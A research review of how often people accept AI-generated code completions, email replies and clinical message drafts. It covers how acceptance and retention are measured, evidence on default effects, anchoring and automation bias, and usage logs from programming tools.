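# Pre-filled AI drafts and suggestions in writing, coding and clinical messaging: how often people accept them, and why

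## What counts as a pre-filled draft, and how acceptance is measured

A pre-filled draft is text that an AI system writes and shows people before they have written their own. It may be half a line of code, a one-sentence answer to an email or a complete reply to a patient. People can accept it, change it or ignore it. Software companies and hospitals count how often people accept it, and researchers use those counts to judge whether the tools help. The counts are hard to interpret because products present their text in different ways and studies define acceptance differently.

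### Three settings

A programmer working in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, writes a comment describing a function that adds up the numbers in an array, starts the function and pauses. Dimmed code, usually called ghost text, appears at the cursor. It comes from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that runs on a large language model (a system trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next). According to VS Code's guide to inline suggestions, Tab accepts the code and Escape dismisses it. The programmer can also accept a single word or keep typing.

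An office worker opens an email on their phone from a colleague who wants to move a meeting. Below the message, Gmail offers a reply written by Google's Gemini model. According to Google's help page, the worker can tap the reply, edit it, and send it. Google announced in January 2026, in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, that these suggested replies would be free for all users.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system used at Stanford's clinics in 2023, in which doctors opened a patient's message and found a reply already drafted. The language model GPT-4 wrote the draft from the patient's message, the last clinic note and selected data from the health record, and the doctor could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum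 and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a draft from a Dutch hospital alongside the reply that was sent. The draft told a patient that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The final reply began with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, and added what further tests might follow. Whether the doctor "used" this draft depends on how use is measured.

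### What happens if the person does nothing

Copilot shows its suggestions as ghost text, which enters the file only if the programmer presses a key to accept it. If the programmer keeps typing, the text disappears, and the usage logs that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used in *When to Show a Suggestion?* count the suggestion as rejected.

A draft behind a button stays unused unless the clinician chooses it. The patient gets no reply until the clinician acts, and the clinician can reply without using the draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* lists three ways clinicians at NYU Langone Health can answer: start from the draft, start from scratch, or use the usual reply screen. The Dutch hospital added some friction (an extra step or delay between seeing AI text and using it). Its clinicians could not send a draft straight from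 the inbox and had to review the message first.

Text that the software has already inserted stays unless the user removes it. Coding agents, which are assistants that carry out a whole task and change several files, work this way. A Copilot agent's edits are already saved to disk when a programmer reviews them in the editor, and VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* notes that running the program or its tests will use them. The two review buttons are labelled "Keep" and "Undo", names GitHub (2025) chose because the software applies and saves the changes while the user is still deciding. If the programmer presses neither button, the agent's code stays. In an older type of session, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, VS Code can also accept the edits automatically after a set delay, though its *AI settings reference* shows that this option is off by default.

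A default is the outcome that takes effect if a person does nothing, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Strictly speaking, only inserted text is a default. Ghost text and drafts behind buttons resemble defaults because they are easy to accept, but the person still has to act to accept them.

Inattention lowers acceptance of ghost text, because a programmer who ignores a suggestion doesn't accept it, but raises acceptance of an agent's edits, which stay in the code unless the programmer removes them. Inertia therefore cannot explain a high acceptance rate for ghost text, but it could explain much of the rate at which agents' edits are kept. This means that findings about defaults in other fields apply more directly to agents than to completions or inbox drafts.

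Once the programmer presses Tab, the completion stays in the file unless the programmer removes it. Similarly, when the doctor clicks "start with draft", the words stay in the reply until the doctor deletes them. Accepting a suggestion turns it from an easy option into the default, which affects any figure for how much accepted text survives.

### Default effect, anchoring and automation bias

The default effect is the rise in how often people choose an option because it is the default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, measure it as the difference between what people choose when they must opt out and what they choose when they must opt in. Organ donation is the standard example. In an experiment that Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, report, respondents could change their answer with one mouse click, yet about twice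 as many ended up as donors under the opt-out wording as under the opt-in wording. The opt-out group did not differ significantly from a group that had no default at all, so the size of a default effect depends on the comparison. (Why defaults work is a separate matter, with its own theories.)

Anchoring happens when people adjust too little from a starting value or text, so their final answer stays closer to it than it otherwise would. For example, if a seller asks £9,000 for a used car, a buyer who would otherwise have offered £6,000 might offer £8,000. A draft can have the same effect. A doctor might delete every word of a drafted reply but still give the same advice, and a count of clicks or surviving words would miss that influence.

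Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. A writer using a spell-checker makes an omission error by overlooking "form" where they meant "from" because the software did not flag it, and a commission error by accepting a wrong correction. The division goes back to a definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was wrong.

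### Ways to count acceptance

The most common measure is the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, define it this way for Copilot and treat acceptance as one stage in a sequence. The editor shows some completions, programmers accept some of those, and some of the accepted completions remain in the code.

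The acceptance rate depends heavily on the stage at which acceptance is counted. Suppose an editor shows a programmer 1,000 completions. The programmer accepts 300 (30%), but soon deletes 100 of them, edits 120 and leaves only 80 (8% of those shown) intact.

| What counts as success (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer accepted the completion | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
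| The programmer accepted it and did not delete it | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| The programmer accepted it and left it intact | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8% |
| Share of accepted completions not deleted | 200 ÷ 300 | 67% |

All four figures are correct. A vendor could advertise the last and a sceptic could quote the third.

Acceptance rates also depend on the denominator. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) divides acceptances by acceptances plus rejections, so the result depends on what counts as a rejection. In the logs that Mozannar and colleagues used, typing past a suggestion is a rejection. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) has a separate "cancel rate" that covers only explicit dismissals, such as pressing Escape or clicking elsewhere. If the invented programmer pressed Escape on 100 of the 700 unaccepted completions and typed past the other 600, the same formula gives 30% if typing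 past counts as a rejection and 75% if it doesn't.

Researchers also disagree about which suggestions to count as accepted. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found that earlier studies used the same label for different behaviours and different labels for similar ones. In their own scheme, a student accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab and leaving the line unchanged, or by typing the suggestion out by hand. A student who presses Tab and immediately edits the line has rejected it. On average, each of the 55 students in their lab study accepted 18.4 suggestions, accepted and then modified 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The acceptance rate is about 25% under the study's rule, and about 50% if suggestions that were later modified or deleted also count.

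Company dashboards also have quirks in how they count acceptance. GitHub counts a click on its Copy button as an acceptance, but not Ctrl+C. It includes lines that an agent writes in the total of lines added, but not in the total of lines suggested. An ordinary acceptance rate, the most popular measure, makes little sense for agents and fits them worse than any other interface. Agents are the only true default, since their text is already in the file without the user having to accept it.

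Clinical studies usually report a utilization rate, the share of replies or messages for which the clinician used the AI draft. For each clinician, Garcia and colleagues divided the number of clicks on "start with draft" by the number of replies for which a draft was available, then averaged the results to get 20%. Pooling these replies across clinicians instead gives about 14%, because clinicians who answered more messages used drafts less often. Including replies that had no draft available lowers the rate to about 11%. A click is also weak evidence that the clinician used the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some clinicians had clicked by accident, and they checked how much of the draft was left in the message.

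Retention is the share of accepted AI text that is still in the final document or code. Measured retention depends on how long after acceptance researchers check. Ziegler and colleagues checked after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed each completion to the last snapshot they had of it, after a median of about 50 minutes and in one case after 283 days. A short window misses late deletions, while a long one includes changes unrelated to the suggestion, since accepted code eventually becomes just another part of the program. A related measure, the "ratio of completed code" in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, is the share of all characters written that came from completions, regardless of individual decisions.

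Researchers often measure how much someone changed a text by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Ziegler and colleagues call a completion "mostly unchanged" if the distance is below 33%. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Changing `count--` to `count++` takes two replacements in seven characters, or 29%, so the line is classed as mostly unchanged even though it now counts up instead of down.

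Word-overlap scores have the same weakness. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret ROUGE-1 as the share of the draft's words that reappear in the message sent. In an invented example, the draft is "Please book a blood test next week" and the reply sent is "Please book a blood test today and stop the tablets". Five of the draft's seven words reappear, so ROUGE-1 is 0.71, but the score does not reflect the added instruction to stop the tablets. BLEU-1 is the share of the reply's words that came from the draft, here five out of ten.

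Both scores need a baseline because two messages on the same subject share some words anyway. In the Dutch study, replies that doctors began from a blank page still had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.16 against the unused draft. Replies that started from the draft but scored below 0.1 on BLEU-1 had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58, which is odd because the two scores should be closer for texts of such similar length (a median of 50 words for the drafts and 37 for the replies). The study's cut-off of 10% overlap is therefore best treated as a rough way to sort replies.

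### What a high rate can mean

GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, a guide for managers, treats a high acceptance rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful, and recommends using the trend in the rate to judge whether developers trust the output. Ziegler and colleagues found some support for this when they matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to their logs. Acceptance rate tracked self-reported productivity better than any measure of persistence did. But the correlation was 0.24, which leaves about 94% of the variation in those reports unexplained, and developers can feel productive without producing good code.

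Acceptance also seems to depend partly on the person's state when a suggestion appears. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion. Their model was right 62% of the time when given only the suggestion and the surrounding code, and 84% of the time when also given what the programmer was doing at that moment. The activity data came from only 21 programmers, who labelled their own sessions afterwards, but the difference in accuracy is large. The researchers also found that choosing which suggestions to show based on how likely they are to be accepted can lower the quality of what programmers see.

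Hutchison and colleagues planted suggestions that worked against what the student was trying to do, and counted how often students accepted them. Students with a higher rate of Tab acceptance tended to accept more of the planted suggestions (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation arises because accepting a planted suggestion with Tab also counts as a Tab acceptance. Still, a student who accepts nearly everything will have a high acceptance rate even if the suggestions are poor.

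The programmer in the invented example could have accepted the 300 completions because the code was good, because pressing Tab was less work than typing, because earlier suggestions had made them trust the tool, or because they were not reading closely. The log would look the same in each case. To separate these causes, researchers need to change one thing at a time. If designers present the same text in a different way and acceptance changes, that is a presentation effect. If they present better or worse text in the same way and acceptance changes, that is a quality effect. The central question about pre-filled drafts is how much of their acceptance comes from each. Quality can also change the effect of presentation, because people who have seen a month of good drafts may check the next one less carefully and be more influenced by how it is presented.

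## Why presentation could raise acceptance: theory and earlier research on defaults

Psychologists studied defaults long before AI drafts existed, and their explanations suggest how presenting the same text differently could raise acceptance. Most of their evidence comes from choices between fixed options, such as pension plans. A draft is different because people can rewrite it and it saves them work. Some acceptance that looks like a default effect may therefore be a sensible way to save time.

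### Three explanations of default effects

In their organ donation research, Johnson and Goldstein proposed three reasons why a default might change what people choose. Keeping the default takes less effort, people may read it as a recommendation, and it may become the reference point against which they judge the alternatives.

Effort includes the physical work of switching and the mental work of deciding what one wants. For a draft, the mental work probably matters more. Clicking "start blank reply" takes no longer than clicking "start with draft", but the doctor then has to work out what to say and type it. Avoiding that work gives people a reason to accept ghost text, even though doing nothing rejects it. With a coding agent, inertia and saved work are both reasons to keep the text.

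The second explanation comes mainly from McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), who argued that people infer from a default what its designer thinks they should do. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication with 602 Americans, added a group that saw no default. Even this group drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. Participants also saw a default of not enrolling as more like having no default than a default of enrolling was. By analogy, a doctor may infer little from a blank reply box, but take a draft in the hospital's record system as a sign that the hospital trusts the software. This would encourage the doctor to accept the draft only if the doctor trusts the hospital. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

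Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, focused on the reference point. They asked participants to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their renovated home and would swap them for another kind without charging for labour. In one group, the installed bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total. In the other, they were compact fluorescents, which cost $54 but use less electricity. In the first experiment, 43.8% of participants chose incandescent bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20.2% when the fluorescents were.

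Participants also wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They tended to list more reasons for keeping the installed bulbs than for replacing them, and to list them earlier. The researchers scored the order from −1 to +1 by subtracting the median position of reasons for the default from that of reasons against it, doubling the result and dividing by the total number of thoughts. Someone who lists two reasons for the default and then two against it scores 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1. Dinner and colleagues explain the pattern with query theory, which holds that people consider reasons for keeping the default and reasons for changing it one after the other, and that the first set makes the second harder to recall.

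In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether the order of reasons causes the effect by telling participants which reasons to list first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when participants began with reasons for the installed bulbs, but the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant when they began with reasons for the alternative. The experiment had only 126 participants in four groups, so these figures are rough.

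A doctor who opens a draft advising a patient to wait three weeks may likewise think first of reasons why three weeks is right. If query theory applies to drafts, asking doctors to write down their own advice before they see the draft should reduce its influence.

Dinner and colleagues found less support for the other two explanations. Participants who said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes were no more likely to keep the default, and neither were those who decided quickly. But switching took almost no effort in the scenario, and people may follow a hint without noticing it. The researchers expect all three causes to matter to varying degrees, depending on the situation.

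### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out with opt-in defaults. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out version raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant opposite effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) says that "many" studies had null or negative results. That is a strong word for 12 out of 58, but the results did vary widely, and chance explains only about 2% of the variation.

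Jachimowicz and colleagues had two raters judge how far the default in each study acted as a recommendation, saved effort or set a reference point. Effects were larger where defaults acted more strongly as recommendations or reference points. Saving effort made no measurable difference, but the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out, so the analysis had little chance of detecting an effect of effort. Most of the variation in effects remained unexplained.

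*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* provides further evidence that effort matters. It sorts interventions by the mental process they act on, and those that act on effort had the largest average effect of the six types, at 0.52 standard deviations. Across all types, adding friction changed behaviour about as much as removing it (0.26 against 0.29). Designers of AI tools can remove friction by letting people insert a draft with one key, or add it by making them open and review the draft first.

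*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* covers nine changes to defaults in hospital record systems, all of which improved the measured outcomes. In one study, staff ordered a platelet count after a blood transfusion for 7% of patients before the default changed, 59.4% afterwards and 7.5% once the researchers changed it back. This reversal makes explanations other than the default unlikely. However, the reviewers rated three of the studies at serious risk of bias, and a test order is much simpler to accept than a paragraph of advice.

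Time pressure may strengthen the effect. White and colleagues found in four experiments that short decision times increased the advantage of defaults that favoured acting. This suggests that clinicians would rely on drafts more when their inboxes are full than when they have time to spare. The finding is compatible with that of Dinner and colleagues, whose participants set their own pace.

The 27-point average is still a poor forecast for AI drafts because it measures the difference between two opposite defaults, while the natural comparison for a draft is a page without one. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, consent was 40 points higher in the opt-out group than in the opt-in group, but only 3 points higher than in the group with no default.

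A default can also have a large effect on what people agree to but a smaller one on what follows. Johnson and Goldstein found that consent rates for organ donation were nearly 60 percentage points higher in opt-out countries than in opt-in countries, but donations were only about 16% higher. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many, including investment in transplant services. Similarly, a button that doubles the number of drafts people open may have far less effect on the words they send.

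### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers and journals are quicker to publish positive results than null ones, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too high. Researchers disagree about how much too high it is for nudges, a broad category of changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. They reported moderate publication bias but kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

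Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of how results go missing. The average effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data fitted an effect about as well as no effect. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. Despite the paper's title, it remains unclear whether the kind of nudge most relevant to this report has an effect.

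Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They exempt defaults from the warning in their title, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exemption depends on how reliable that meta-analysis is. Its checks suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, and allowing for them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because one of the tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

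Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to pooling such different nudges, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, the reply from Maier's team, agreed that the variation was important. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the corrections themselves. About 91% of the effects in the data are positive. The models arrive at an average near zero by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean, which implies many unpublished negative results. The data can be explained without those unpublished results if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot.

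Replication Index also calculates that positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is only limited reassurance, because if true effects were centred exactly on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. But the objection to assuming symmetry is a good one, and we can't tell from the data alone which view is right.

Larger reviews have the same difficulty. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses, in which the average effect fell from 0.27 to about zero after correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice had the highest estimate, 0.40, but the difference from other kinds was not statistically reliable. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered incentives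 and training as well as nudges, and its average fell from 0.173 to 0.063, which is small but clearly above zero. *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?* (Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues, 2024) found a corrected average indistinguishable from zero for digital nudges towards greener choices, though the effects varied enough that some may work. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate interventions without financial incentives.

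Defaults probably influence choices, and the platelet orders suggest that the influence is strong in some settings. The literature is much less useful for predicting which settings those are, so the size of the effect for AI drafts has to be measured in experiments on AI drafts.

### Anchoring on a text

A draft can also influence people who don't keep it, through anchoring. The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

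Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, concluded that people adjust too little from a starting value because they stop at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are willing and able to keep looking. Suppose a doctor would normally schedule a follow-up appointment in two weeks but thinks anything from one to three weeks is reasonable. If the draft suggests six weeks, the doctor may shorten it to three and leave it there.

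Their experiments used starting values that participants came up with themselves, such as 1776 when estimating the year George Washington became president. A value that somebody else supplies may instead work by bringing matching facts to mind, much as query theory would predict. The software supplies the draft, so both processes could be involved.

A text is a more complicated anchor than a number. The wheel gave participants no useful information and saved them no work, so its influence on their answers was plainly a bias. A good draft gives useful information and saves work, so a doctor may move towards its advice because they learned something from it, or may keep its sentences to save time. To show that anchoring is a problem, researchers need drafts with known flaws, or a comparison with what similar people write without a draft.

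People can also edit one part of a text and leave another alone, for example by making the tone warmer without reconsidering the advice. There are usually many acceptable ways to write a reply, so they may reach one after very little editing. Omissions are a particular risk because a draft that fails to mention a side effect may contain no wrong sentence for the doctor to correct. The doctor in the Dutch norovirus example did add information that the draft lacked, but one edited reply can't show whether doctors generally add enough.

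### When it is rational to accept without checking

Someone who accepts drafts without checking them is not necessarily making a mistake. Checking takes time, and a simple cost model shows when it is worth doing. Let q be the chance that a draft is sound, L the loss if a flawed draft goes out, v the cost of checking, e the cost of fixing a flaw and w the cost of writing afresh. All costs are in the same unit, such as minutes. If checking catches every flaw and a fresh reply has none, the expected costs are:

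- Send the draft unread: (1 − q)L
- Check it and fix any flaw: v + (1 − q)e
- Write afresh: w

Sending a draft unread is better than checking it when (1 − q)L < v + (1 − q)e, which simplifies to (1 − q)(L − e) < v. Catching a flaw reduces the loss by L − e, so checking is worthwhile only if that reduction, multiplied by the chance of a flaw, is greater than the effort of checking.

Suppose that writing a message takes 10 units of effort, checking a draft takes 2 and fixing one takes 6. If sending a flawed draft does harm equal to 15 units, sending unread is better than checking when q, the probability that the draft has no flaw, is above 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. If the harm equals 60 units, q has to be above 1 − 2/54, or about 0.96.

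| Chance the draft is sound (q) | Send unread, L = 15 | Send unread, L = 60 | Check and fix | Write afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 10 |

If drafts are sound 90% of the time, a programmer writing a throwaway script (L = 15) should accept them unread, while a doctor answering a question about medication (L = 60) should check them. Writing afresh is never the best choice with these numbers, because even a draft that is certain to need fixing takes only 8. If fixing took 10, people should write their own text whenever q was below 0.2.

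The programmer would uncritically accept every draft, including the flawed ones, and this would be rational. A default effect therefore cannot be identified from an acceptance rate alone.

Dinner and colleagues doubt that this kind of reasoning explains defaults in general, because defaults have large effects even on retirement savings, where a few hours' thought would be well worthwhile. Their argument is weaker for drafts, because choosing a pension plan is a rare, high-stakes decision, while a programmer may see hundreds of completions in a day, most of which matter little.

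Presentation can also change what it is rational to do, so a real presentation effect is not always a bias. If the software displays a draft prominently only when it is likely to be good, prominence is evidence of a higher q. A user who raises q from 0.75 to 0.80 for that reason crosses the threshold for L = 15 and should stop checking.

In this model, people could go wrong by overestimating q after a month of good drafts, or by ignoring losses that fall on someone else. Suppose a flawed message causes a total loss of 60, but the doctor counts only 15 because the patient bears the rest. At q = 0.85, the doctor would send the draft unread, with an expected total loss of 9, compared with 2.9 if the doctor had checked it. People who are bad at spotting flaws also have less reason to look for them. If checking catches only half the flaws, it is worth half as much, and the threshold for L = 60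 drops from about 0.96 to 0.93.

Researchers can test the rational account by making a draft slightly harder to reach. At q = 0.9 and L = 60, checking and fixing a draft takes 2.6 minutes and writing from scratch takes 10, so the draft saves 7.4 minutes. An extra click takes about a second. If that click greatly reduced use among people who knew the draft was there and how good such drafts usually were, the time saved could not explain the drop.

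### Separating presentation from quality

The simplest way to measure the presentation effect and the quality effect together is to randomly assign people to four groups. The percentages below are invented examples of the share of tasks in which people use the draft.

| | Prominent | On request | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good text | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Bad text | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
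| **Quality effect** | 25 points | 30 points | |

Experiments that present the same text in different ways fill a row, which isolates the effect of presentation. Experiments that vary the quality of the draft but present it the same way fill a column, which isolates the effect of quality.

Comparing two cases that differ in both model quality and presentation mixes the two effects. If a company improved its model and made drafts more prominent in the same update, use might rise from 10% to 60%. Presentation would account for 20 or 25 of those 50 points, depending on which change one counts first, but the company would see only the total in its logs.

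The row for bad text is better evidence of whether prominence does harm, because more use of good text may just mean that people noticed something helpful. In the invented figures, prominence also leads people to use bad drafts that most would otherwise not have used, and it narrows the gap in use between good and bad text from 30 points to 25. Using the bad drafts could still be rational if participants had reason to expect good ones, so experimenters need to control what people believe about quality as well as the quality itself.

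Researchers also have to choose the denominator carefully. Suppose 100 people can each request a good draft for one task, 50 do, and 40 of them use it. That is 40% of all tasks but 80% of the drafts that people saw. The second figure makes drafts on request look more popular than prominently displayed ones, because people who ask for a draft usually want one already. A fair comparison has to include every task in which a draft was available, even if the person never asked to see it.

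## Usage logs from programming: what is accepted and what survives

Usage logs cover months of real work, and those from programming are the most detailed, because editors record key presses and version-control systems record what later happens to the code. But logs can't fill in that four-way comparison, because most products present all their text in one way and nobody assigns good and bad drafts at random.

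### Who accepts completions

When AI code completion was new, programmers accepted roughly a quarter to a third of the suggestions they saw, both in GitHub Copilot and in Google's internal tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Copilot study in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions. These figures come from models that are long out of date.

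Jiang and colleagues' own data come from a large technology company whose internal tool shows suggestions as ghost text. Their logs cover 113 developers on 12 projects over six months, and about 66,000 suggestions that developers accepted or rejected (the paper gives the total as both 66,329 and 66,239). The researchers compared accepted with rejected suggestions on more than 50 features, and counted a feature as different only if the difference was statistically significant and met a minimum size. Ignoring ties, one type of suggestion had to score higher than the other in at least 57% of random pairs of an accepted and a rejected suggestion to meet that minimum.

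Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more in the previous seven days, or if acceptance had been high on the project. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the preceding code and the time of day did not meet the threshold for an association with acceptance.

The researchers then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features. On data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, it predicted the developer's decision correctly 92% of the time. They report an 87% improvement over asking a language model directly, which implies that the language model was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The two most useful features were the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of the editor. Knowing who is being asked and when seems to be enough to predict acceptance very well, even with little information about the suggested code.

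One possible reason is habit, since some people press Tab readily and will do so next week too. Another is the mix of tasks. A developer who writes routine code for two weeks will accept many suggestions in both, even if they judge each one on its merits. The tool may also suit some people's work better, for example because the model works well with their programming language or libraries.

The project results give some support to explanations based on tasks and fit, since several developers with different personal habits work on the same project. Accepted suggestions also came from projects with less existing code before the cursor. Jiang and colleagues link this to the early stages of work, when developers may be more open to ideas. However, with only 12 projects, a few enthusiastic developers could determine a whole project's rate. Researchers could separate the explanations by following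 developers who change projects. If habit matters most, their acceptance rates should stay similar after the move.

Of the data in these logs, the editor version comes closest to measuring the quality of suggestions. Accepted suggestions came from older versions, and the company's explanation is that the model became less useful as libraries changed and its training data aged. But newer versions also come later, so the same pattern would appear if developers were losing interest in the tool.

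Jiang and colleagues also found that accepted suggestions went to developers with longer average waiting times. They suggest that the model writes better code when it has more time, but in their data the time taken to generate an individual suggestion made no appreciable difference to whether it was accepted. The waiting times probably reflect something else about those developers or their projects.

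For comparison, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who check code carefully, working on 246 tasks in large open-source projects. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models between February and June 2025.

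The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. That figure excludes three people who used their own subscriptions. It is probably a share of lines, not suggestions, because the researchers collected line counts from Cursor's dashboard. In the survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a typical two-hour task.

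These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and expected strict reviews. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them time. They accepted few suggestions even though they say they read everything, which suggests that the quality of the code kept acceptance low. Models have improved so much since then that the 44% acceptance rate is a poor guide to current tools. The clean-up work is more interesting because it shows that careful developers kept judging the code after accepting it.

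### Accepting in order to inspect

One of the METR developers described accepting AI code and then doing "a lot of simplifying". Programmers may accept a suggestion before they finish evaluating it, a pattern that *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) examined. A suggestion first appears as grey "ghost text", which can't run. Once the programmer accepts it, the editor colours the code and marks errors, and the programmer can test it or undo it. Accepting ten lines may therefore be a quicker way to find out whether they work than studying them in grey.

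If this is common, the acceptance rate overstates how often programmers approve of a suggestion. Suggestions can also stay in the code through inertia, because a programmer who accepts a doubtful one to look at it, and is then distracted, will keep it.

Google's logs give some idea of how much developers edit after accepting a suggestion. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analysed four weeks of data from January and February 2025 on Transform Code, a tool in which developers select code, type an instruction and accept or discard the proposed change. The sample was developers who used it at least 24 times in the month. Their next action after accepting a change was to delete something in 32.9% of cases, to type in 28.7% and to send a new request in 11.9%.

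Liang and colleagues add the first two figures together and report that developers directly edited the code 62% of the time after accepting. This claim is too strong because Nam and colleagues counted only cases where the developer did something else in the same part of the code within ten minutes, so the denominator excludes acceptances that the developer left alone. Some deleting is also part of normal programming. Developers deleted code as their next action after 20.1% of rejections, when the AI's text was no longer there to delete. Deleting was about 13 percentage points more common after acceptances, and this difference is a better, though still rough, sign of how often people trim what they have just accepted.

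Liang and colleagues followed accepted code for longer. Their data come from a VS Code extension that offered completions from 20 language models from 2024 or early 2025 and saved the open file whenever the developer paused for a second. The data cover 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. They also include 53,600 edits, each recorded as a pair of snapshots from before and after a change, so a single completion edited for weeks can contribute hundreds.

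Developers did most of their editing soon after acceptance. They abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Over the whole history, completions tended to end up either intact or deleted. In 36% of cases, the developer had added less than 5% of the final code. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers expect a completion to be usable almost at once and delete it if it isn't.

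It isn't entirely clear what "abandoned" covers. For a later analysis, the researchers dropped every history that ended with no code left, which reduced the number from 5,831 to 4,710. Developers had therefore deleted about 19% of the completions outright by the end. The 31% probably also includes code they gave up on in other ways, such as by turning it into a comment so that it no longer runs.

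Removals made up 9% of all edits, compared with 21% of first edits, because a developer can usually delete a completion only once but may change one that stays dozens of times. More than half of all edits (56%) changed what the code did, for example by adding a new condition, and most of the rest fixed its quality or adapted names and values. A team that measured quality by the share of edits that are deletions would rate the completions much higher than a team that counted how many survived.

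The timing partly supports the idea that people accept suggestions in order to inspect them. Removals came earliest, on average 23.6 minutes after acceptance, followed by fixes to code quality at 28.3 minutes and customisation at 49.3. But 24 minutes is much longer than a quick look should take, though a few very late removals may have raised the average. The researchers also discarded snapshots taken within ten seconds of the previous one, so we can't tell from the data how often programmers accepted a suggestion, glanced at it and undid it straight away.

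The choice of model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much of the code remained. This is weak evidence that quality hardly matters, because the sample includes only completions that developers had already accepted. If a weak model writes many bad suggestions and developers reject them, the few they accept may be as good as a strong model's. For the same reason, the result is little help in judging whether better models raise acceptance.

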